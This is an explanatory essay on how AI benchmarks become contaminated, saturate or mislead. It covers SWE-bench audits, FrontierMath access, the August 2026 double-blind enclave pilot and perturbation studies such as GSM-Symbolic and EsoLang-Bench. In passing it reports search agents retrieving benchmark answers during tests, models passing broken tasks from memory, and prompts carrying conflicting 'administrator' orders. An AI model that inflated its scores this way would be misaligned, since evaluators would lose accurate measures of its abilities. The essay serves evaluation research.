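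LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues also introduced in 2024, covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Its questions draw on recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and each has a fixed correct answer, so scoring doesn't require another model. White and colleagues planned to replace the whole set about every six months. LiveBench tests every model on the same current edition, whereas LiveCodeBench chooses questions by each model's cutoff. A model trained after a LiveBench edition appeared may therefore have seen some of it.

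A rolling test works only as long as someone keeps adding new problems. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so none are new to a model whose training data run into 2026. Comparing two models leaves fewer problems, because each problem must be new to both. If one model's data end in June 2024 and the other's in January 2025, only the problems from February to April 2025 qualify. Scoring each model on all the problems that postdate its own training data would give a larger sample, but one model might then face harder contests than the other.

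Rolling tests also lack the matched control that GSM1k had, so lower scores on problems released after the cutoff could be due only to harder problems. New contest problems may still require familiar methods.

### How a public benchmark wears out

The questions in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, were never secret. Each task is a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a change that fixes it. To pass, the change must satisfy a set of tests. The project's developers wrote some of these tests for their own fix, and the model does not see those. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

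OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers examined the problems, with at least six people reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that was missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

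These figures describe only the hardest problems, but 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model with no way of knowing the missing details could pass at most about 84% of the benchmark. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the slowdown was weak evidence about the limits of the models.

Some models could supply the details missing from the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of the software.

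OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that brought out memorised material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original repair after seeing a short hint. Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a task and its repair, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that another repair had removed, along with a comment above them. This last example is weaker evidence, because those lines were in the project's public code before the repair, so it shows that the model knew the code but not necessarily the solution. OpenAI published examples of strong contamination but did not say how many of the 500 problems produced it.

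OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of longer coding tasks. When OpenAI had questioned models about those tasks, it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken. In a separate human review, five engineers examined each suspicious task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

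In SWE-bench Pro, overly strict tests and incomplete instructions lower scores by making good models fail, while tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 65.9% by the engineers' count of faults, or 72.6% by the agents' count. The top model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 105 broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 56 by the agents' count. Some of those passes may be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memory.

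### Why a score can rise

A rise from 23.3% to 80.3% could have several causes, and each leaves different evidence:

| Cause | What a tester would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The questions or answers leaked | Higher scores on the published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| The developer trained on similar tasks | Similar scores on old and new questions of that type, but lower scores when the same skill appears in another format |
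| The model improved | Gains on new questions and in other formats too |
| The scoring is faulty | Passes and failures that change when an expert reads the answers |

More than one of these explanations can be true. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found both leakage and faulty scoring, and the two reinforced each other, since a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs. Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the rise on SWE-bench Pro because OpenAI found little of it there. Coding models probably improved a great deal in those eight months, but nobody can tell how much of the 57-point rise this explains without a new set of equally difficult tasks. SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks from private code repositories, and comparing scores on the private and public tasks would help if the two sets are equally hard.

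Training on similar tasks is the hardest cause to classify. A company that trains a model on thousands of software repairs makes it better at software repair, which customers may want. But software repair is then familiar work for the model, so a tester looking for OOD weakness learns little from the high score about how the model handles unfamiliar work.

### How private questions get out

A test set kept off the web still reaches the developer when it is run through an API. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the model's owner can see every prompt in plain text. The provider can promise not to log the prompts or train on them, but the tester has to trust that promise, and stored prompts could still end up in a later training set by accident. The tester keeps the answer key, but this gives limited protection because the developer could have experts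 or a stronger model answer the questions.

Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with GSM1k. They assumed that providers did not normally train on such data, but held back a small number of finished questions. If a newer model does clearly better on the questions sent in earlier tests than on equally hard ones that were held back, the sent questions have probably leaked into its training data.

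Researchers have also given public test material to model developers by running it through their models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and estimated that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after their release. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations in the ChatGPT web interface but, from March 2023, not on API data unless the customer agreed. Outsiders do not know which of these samples, if any, OpenAI used for training.

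A developer may also receive the questions directly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. It then became widely known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It also withheld a smaller set of problems from OpenAI.

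Critics objected that nobody outside could check a verbal agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap between that and the December score does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the December model was a different one, OpenAI had probably used more compute, and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems. But access can affect a score even if the developer doesn't train on the questions. A developer who knows what a test contains can collect similar problems, or choose between versions of a model by how well they do on the test.

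Scores alone can leak information in the same way. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, before releasing Llama 4. Trask and colleagues describe the practice as testing many variants and publishing the top scorer. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about two points too high on average, even if the developer never sees a question.

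Models that can search the web can also find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Ziwen Han and colleagues reported that search agents found copies of the benchmarks, with answers, on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. An agent with web access may find the answer even to a question newer than its training cutoff, so testers have to block the pages that carry the answers or read the agent's record of its searches.

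### Do private tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how long private and public ones remain useful, although private ones should last longer if their questions leak slowly. The paper advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. They measure this with an index between 0 and 1:

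S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the estimated random error in the difference between them. When the top five scores are close together compared with that error, R is small and S is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference between private and public tests. "No difference found" is therefore a safer conclusion than "private tests saturate just as fast". A tester looking for OOD weakness also needs secrecy to keep leaks from inflating scores, but the index measures saturation, which can happen without leaks or inflation. If every leading model has mastered a skill, a secret test of that skill will saturate too, and its scores will still be accurate.

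The index, S, depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. For example, suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. With an effective size of 20 questions, the error in the difference is 9.9 points and S is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. With all 400 questions, the error is 2.2 points and S is 0.44, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same category.

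Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error and therefore a lower index. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

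Despite these doubts, the practical advice from Akhtar and colleagues still holds. They recommend larger tests, regular new questions and rotating hidden subsets. A tester with only API access can follow this by dividing a private set into batches and retiring each batch after sending it to a provider. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a larger version of the same idea. AILuminate is a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve.

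### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

The first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model used prompts from that reserve. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google announced it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used the reserved AILuminate prompts, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

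The test took place in a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory with keys held in the hardware, so the company that owns the computer cannot read what is inside. Researchers had tried the approach before with less at stake. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits*, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used public material, with GPT-2 as the model and five rows of test data.

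OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, supplied the software that coordinates the two sides. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which in AVERI's case worked roughly as follows:

1. Google prepared the model's weights and the code that runs it. AVERI prepared the prompts and its evaluation code.
2. One side started the enclave on Google's cloud service. The side that does this can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
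3. Each side asked the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software running in it and checked the fingerprint against the expected value. This check is called attestation.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its material for the other to practise on. This step is optional.
5. Each side sent its material to the enclave in encrypted form. Code could run only after both sides had approved it. In the full design, either side may black out secret parts of its code, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
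6. The enclave ran the model on the prompts. AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results, and afterwards gave Google a confidential report.

The two sides therefore saw different things:

| Material | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| The model's replies | No | Yes |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Grades | Through AVERI's confidential report | Yes |

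This protects against accidents much better than an ordinary API test does, because no readable prompts end up in Google's logs. It protected less completely against a determined company. MINT Research reports that rewriting the model to run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what it contained, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

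These gaps matter because, in this pilot, Google owned the model under test and also provided the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against the user, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave on another company's cloud, with software that anyone can rebuild, would remove much of that dependence.

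The method is also unavailable to most outside testers, because it needs the developer's cooperation. The encryption itself slows computation by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues, and the main burden is legal agreements and code review. The pilot's model fitted on a single graphics processor. Larger models would need encrypted clusters, which are the project's stated next goal.

Even perfect secrecy would not prove that the test is good. Neither AVERI nor Google published a score, and outsiders cannot check the grading because only AVERI graded the replies. The procedure also does not establish that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers. MLCommons warns in its notes on AILuminate that experts, not real users, wrote the prompts, which were meant to be clear-cut, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and the automatic grading.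 It says a good result means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness.

Secret prompts can still resemble a model's training data. Developers can train on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts, which cover the same kinds of hazard as the test, so a model may be well adapted to the test's style without having seen any of its questions. Secrecy can also make a bad test harder to correct. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks and the tests. If a private benchmark contains similar faults, only the few people with access can find them.

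## Does a model's skill survive when the problem is changed?

The new questions in GSM1k cost about $180,000 to write. A tester can get new questions more cheaply by altering old ones, and can choose the alteration to find out what a model's success depends on. A perturbation changes a test question in a controlled way that has a known effect on the correct answer. The original question can serve as the matched control, as long as the change doesn't make the question harder.

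### Five kinds of change

Consider this problem: "Mia has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils. How many are left?" The options are 20, 28 and 36, and the correct answer is 28. A tester can change it in five ways, listed roughly from the most familiar result to the least:

| Change | New version | Correct answer | What stays the same | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar has 4 boxes of 11 pencils and gives away 9. | 35 | The method and, ideally, the difficulty | The model remembered the original, or its arithmetic is weak |
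| Irrelevant addition | The problem also mentions that Mia's brother has 5 pens. | 28 | The calculation and the answer | The model uses information it doesn't need, or the addition looked relevant |
| Reworded or reordered answers | The options become 20, 36 and "none of the other answers". | None of the other answers | The question and the calculation | The model recognised the right option instead of working it out |
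| Changed method | Mia gives away 8 pencils from each box. | 12 | The subject, the numbers and most of the wording | The model applied a remembered method |
| Changed rule | All the numbers are in base 9. | 27 | The steps of reasoning | The skill is tied to the usual rule |

In the last version, "12" means eleven, so Mia starts with 33 pencils and keeps 25, which is 27 in base 9.

Wrong answers can also suggest why a model failed. A model that answers 28 to the fourth version probably used the old method, and one that answers 28 to the fifth probably ignored the base. An answer of 13 to the fourth version looks more like an arithmetic error.

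### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated the first kind of change. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then filled each template with new values 50 times to make 5,000 questions. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and the paper concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

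Critics first asked whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. A model that can solve 80% of such problems could easily score from 72 to 88 on the 100 originals. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested the published scores for statistical significance. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. When they pooled seven models to reduce overlap between related ones, the drop was barely significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and not significant for the smallest (p = 0.078).

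Ivanova and colleagues had only average scores, so their test could not account for which problems each model got wrong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that lets each of the 100 problems have its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change, before any correction for the number of models tested. The other 12 may also have dropped slightly, because 100 original problems are too few to rule out a small drop.

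The second objection is that the new numbers were harder. *GSM-Symbolic*'s example template comes from a problem with 62 toys, where the answer is 14 bouncy balls. In the template, the total runs from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition and estimated the effect of these larger numbers. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, but 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's actual 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

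Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared all the questions and found that it did. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Here n runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For Mia's pencils, γ is log 3 + log 12 + log 8, or about 2.46, and for Omar's it is 2.60. When γ was controlled for, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

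The remaining effects had several apparent causes. Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy on the new versions when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the loss probably came from arithmetic errors. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a change only with the original prompt. Large numbers did not explain it, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the study left out the four OpenAI models in the original paper, so it provides little evidence about hosted models.

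### Irrelevant additions

*GSM-Symbolic* reported much larger drops when a problem contained an extra statement that should not affect the answer. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models lost up to 65%. Ivanova and colleagues, who were sceptical of the other drops, found that this drop was statistically significant for every model.

The statements themselves may not have been irrelevant, however. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new run in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the altered questions, so the new test had to recreate them:

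1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one extra statement for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable.
2. GPT-5.5 judged whether each statement was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.
3. The main comparison used only the 117 problems whose additions GPT-5.5 had judged truly irrelevant.

Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper when all 945 additions were used. With only the 117 that passed the check, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One rejected addition said that the goods in a problem had been on sale for €12 each last month, so a careful reader might wonder which of the two prices to use. An accepted addition said that a worker had taken unpaid leave in February, in a question about a later month.

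This test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the original paper appeared. Its loss therefore shrank because the questions became clearer, not because the model had improved.

The check has two problems. A sample of 117 questions could miss a loss of a few points. A strong model may label an addition "ambiguous" because the addition is tempting, and the filter would then remove the very cases that would reveal a weakness. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge instead, it kept 36% of the additions rather than 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the second problem less serious, but human readers would be better judges of what a reasonable person would ignore.

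### Changed answer options

A tester can change the answers to a multiple-choice question without changing the question itself. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi and colleagues sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced each correct answer, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician then confirmed that the replacement was correct for 68 of the questions.

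The study gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and prompted them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were reasoning models, and the other four were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers judged that such models were not ready for clinical work, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

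Using the same questions in both versions controls for medical knowledge, but probably not for difficulty. A model can answer the original by picking the best option even if it is unsure about some of the others, but in the new version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. This is especially hard in medicine, where a question often asks for the most appropriate next step and the second-best step may be defensible. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions because the replacement did not leave a clearly correct answer.

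A fall in accuracy could come from reliance on familiar answers, from the extra difficulty of ruling out every other option, or from a habit of avoiding "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams. Two more controls would help separate these explanations. A tester could replace a wrong option with the phrase and leave the correct answer in place. If accuracy falls there too, the phrase itself is a distraction. Doctors could also answer both versions, which would show how much harder the new one is for people who know the subject. The sample is also small, with 68 questions each worth about 1.5 percentage points.

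*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a later audit that also replaces correct MedQA answers with a negation. It keeps only the questions that the tested model first answered correctly, to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of a failure. But this selection exaggerates the drop in accuracy. If a model guesses on 20 questions with four options each, it will get about five right by luck. Those five are kept, and the model will probably miss most of them the next time, even if they are unchanged. Asking the unchanged questions a second time would measure this effect. The audit also tells models that more than one option may be correct, which makes the questions harder before any answer is replaced.

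### A changed method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes two kinds of small edit to the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The original solution method still works after a simple perturbation but not after a hard one.

An invented example shows the difference:

- Original: find the smallest value of x² + 6x. Completing the square gives (x + 3)² − 9, so the answer is −9.
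- Simple perturbation: find the smallest value of x² + 8x. The same method gives −16.
- Hard perturbation: find the smallest value of x³ − 12x for positive x. Completing the square is no use here, but calculus shows that the minimum is at x = 2, where the value is −16.

If a model does well on the simple version and badly on the hard one, it can't merely have memorised the original answer. It may have learned to connect this kind of wording with one method. But the hard version also needs more advanced mathematics, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) also note in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* that the change makes the problems more complex. The simple version therefore controls well for the wording but poorly for the difficulty.

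Ordinary calculus exercises would be a useful second control. If the model solves them but tries to complete the square on x³ − 12x, its weakness is in choosing a method. If it fails them too, it lacks the mathematics, and its failure on the altered problem is not evidence that it struggles with unfamiliar problems.

### Changed rules

Wu and colleagues call a task with changed rules a counterfactual task. They describe a task as a function that gives an answer y for an input x in a world w:

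y = f_w(x)

A task's world is the set of conditions under which it takes place, such as the number base. The default world has the conditions that most texts assume. A counterfactual world changes one of these conditions but keeps the general procedure the same.

Wu and colleagues built 11 of these tasks, each with a comprehension check like the one for base 9. Apart from arithmetic and programming, they included the following:

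| Task | Default world | Altered world | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises agree with common sense | The premises contradict it | Say which of two premises is true |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting positions | Knights and bishops trade places | Say where these pieces start |
| Find the fingering for a guitar chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings have a different tuning | Name the first three notes on each string |
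| Write code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the picture |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Each feature is the same on all three cards or different on all three | The number of shapes must follow neither pattern | Say whether a given trio is valid |

The tests covered the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3, and the second-largest PaLM-2. The main tests gave no worked examples. The models usually beat chance in the altered worlds but did consistently worse than in the default ones, whether or not the prompt asked them to think step by step. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the checks that it understood the altered rule, so misunderstanding can't account for most of its drop in performance. The other models failed these checks more often, which makes their results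 harder to interpret.

The drawings show that a model can understand a rule without fully applying it. When asked to draw an upside-down house, GPT-4 put the extra line in the right place for an upside-down picture but drew the house upright. When it did turn an object over, the drawing was often simpler or worse than the upright version.

As the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that the model had memorised part of base-10 addition. However, a model that converts each number to decimal and back also has more chances to make a mistake when the numbers are longer, which could also explain the pattern.

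With up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 improved at addition in unusual bases, but it still did substantially worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, and the gains were levelling off.

Other results suggest that some skill carries over. Models that did well in the default world generally did well in the altered one, and so did GPT-4 on easier versions of the same task. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. They also suspect that people would do worse under altered rules when short of time but would manage with enough of it. They did not test this, so the study does not show that models depend more on familiar rules than people do.

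### Unfamiliar symbols

More recent models lose less when only the symbols change. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples of a transformation and asked them to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. For instance, a model might see 0 0 1 become 1 0 0. The altered version replaces every 0 with "a" and every 1 with "b", so the model sees a a b become b a a. The structure is identical, so the original is an unusually close matched control.

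| Model | Original symbols | Replaced symbols | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% | −17.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.2% | 22.8% | −17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% | −4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% | −4.0 |

A smaller gap between scores with original and replaced symbols is an improvement only if the score with the original symbols doesn't fall. The gap narrowed by 13.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but only 4.9 of those points came from better results with replaced symbols. The other 8.8 came from worse results with the original ones. Small mismatches in the table are due to rounding.

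Some of the other scores suggest problems with the set-up. The open model Qwen3-8B scored exactly 0% on everything, although the slightly larger Qwen3-14B scored 14.2% overall. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13.1%, less than half as much as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Faults in formatting or in collecting the replies could cause such results, and these faults would affect the gaps too.

The tasks also have a weakness by design. Language models wrote each rule as a program f, together with a second program g that reverses it, and a computer checked that the two cancel out:

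g(f(x)) = x

This ensures that the rule gives one output for each input and loses no information. The examples can still fit more than one rule, so it doesn't guarantee that each task has a unique solution, although Ma and colleagues say it does. A model that sees [1, 2] become [2, 4] could reasonably infer either that each number doubles or that the first goes up by one and the second by two. This ambiguity may help explain why the best model scored only 39.8% on a subset of tasks, but people scored 68.5% on that subset, so many of the tasks were solvable. Ambiguity should matter less to the comparison between symbols, because both versions contain it.

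### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at five levels, to the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. A language model wrote the changed problems, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673. Four models then answered the accepted problems and, as a matched control, the original problems three times each.

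The study counts a model as collapsed at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original problems. For o4-mini, which scored 98.0%, the threshold was 78.4%. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed under paraphrasing, typos, new formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o mini collapsed under irrelevant sentences and extra background, and the small open model Phi-4-mini collapsed under typos.

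All four collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. These ranged from suggestions at the mildest level to orders supposedly from an administrator at the strongest. Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, but it is debatable whether obeying such an order is a mistake, since a model may have no way of knowing which part of the prompt the user means.

Performance fell most on problems with impossible premises. If Mia has 36 pencils, for example, she can't give away 50, and a good answer would point this out instead of giving −14. The three hosted models recognised the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of such cases, while Phi-4-mini did so in 47%. The strongest model, o4-mini, was no better at this than GPT-4o mini.

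The original problems are not a matched control for this result, because they require a number and the impossible ones require an objection. The prompt also told the models to return a final numerical answer in a machine-readable format, which may have discouraged them from objecting. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the models recognised 92% to 95% of questions with essential information missing under the same instructions. The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o mini graded all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and no human checked a sample of the grades.

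All four models were at least a year old when the study appeared in August 2026. Its results on impossible premises are a good reason to test newer models for the same weakness, but they don't show that newer models still have it.

### Open what-if questions

*WhatIfBench*, introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), tests newer models on 220 questions with no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The final score is the average of two measures: the share of causal links in the response that the response itself supports, and how well the response meets a list of criteria written for the question. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.33.

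These scores don't establish an OOD weakness, because the main comparison has no matched control. A matching factual question, such as how the spread of smartphones changed daily life, would give a baseline if it were scored on the same kind of criteria. The questions may also be familiar, since they came from public sites such as Quora and xkcd's *What If?*, where people had often discussed them at length.

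The most relevant finding is how often weak responses, those scoring below 60, drifted away from the imagined premise. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The model could be falling back on assumptions from the familiar world, but the drift could also come from careless writing in a long answer. GPT-5.4 scored the responses and may have favored GPT-5.5 for writing in its own family's style, although its scores agreed fairly well with human judgments.

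The newest models tested with a matched control in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, on problems with irrelevant additions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on problems with replaced symbols. All three are older than the leading models of late 2026.

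## When does a collapse in score show a limit of the model, and when a limit of the test?

The altered problems described so far usually lower models' scores by between a few points and a few tens of points. In March 2026, models then close to the best available dropped nearly 90 points on a programming benchmark. By June, the benchmark's two authors and a colleague had reported a set-up in which the drop almost disappeared for one model.

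Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave models 80 short programming problems, from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals. The models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of bytes and change them one step at a time.
- Befunge-98 lays the program out on a grid, and execution can travel in four directions.
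- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has functions but no variables.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' compliments and insults set the values.

The March version tested GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking through their APIs. A program passed only if its output exactly matched the expected output on each of six tests. With direct prompting, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any language, and every solved problem was among the 20 easiest. The control used the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. A revision from May 2026 gives control scores for four models, all of which solved 98.8% or 100% of the problems.

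### Is a rare language only unfamiliar?

Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because GitHub, the main public site for code, has 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer repositories in them than in Python. They also argue that developers have no economic reason to train models on languages that nobody uses at work, because the data would be costly to collect and might make the models worse at languages that customers use. They conclude that the gap between Python and Brainfuck scores measures how far a model depends on its training data instead of on reasoning that carries over to other languages.

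This conclusion holds only if the two versions are equally hard apart from their familiarity. They use the same algorithm, but the programs are very different. Adding two integers takes one line of Python. Brainfuck has only bytes from 0 to 255 and reads "12" as two characters, so the program itself has to handle digits, carrying and minus signs. One Brainfuck program that later passed all six tests for this problem was 24,500 characters long.

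In the May revision, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not reduce leading models to single-digit scores, since models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But an olympiad proof needs insight, which is a different kind of difficulty from writing thousands of symbols in a row without a mistake, as a Brainfuck program requires. Sharma and Chopra also concede that a firm causal claim would require an invented language of matched complexity, with some models trained on it more than others.

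An outside tester can't control a model's training but could build a fairer comparison, such as a restricted Python that allows only Brainfuck's eight operations on a row of bytes. A model that also failed in this restricted Python would be struggling mainly with programming such a primitive machine, rather than with Brainfuck's strange notation.

### What the models had to work with

The benchmark used five prompting conditions. These are the scores of the GPT model in the two languages where models did best:

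| Condition | What the model received | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Documentation and the problem | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Three examples | Three solved programs as well | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Direct feedback | Its last program and the test results, for up to five rounds | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Coder and critic | A critic's written advice after each failure | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Planner, coder and critic | A plan in pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) first, then criticism | 5.0% | 8.8% |

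Adding solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points across all models and languages, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra suggest that examples can't make up for missing knowledge of a language. However, the examples listed in the May revision have the same titles and numbers as problems in the test, which casts doubt on this result. A model that copied them out would have solved 3 of the 80 problems, but the GPT model solved 2 in Brainfuck, and no model solved any in Whitespace. Either the list is wrong or the models failed to copy a correct program from the prompt, and reading the replies would show which.

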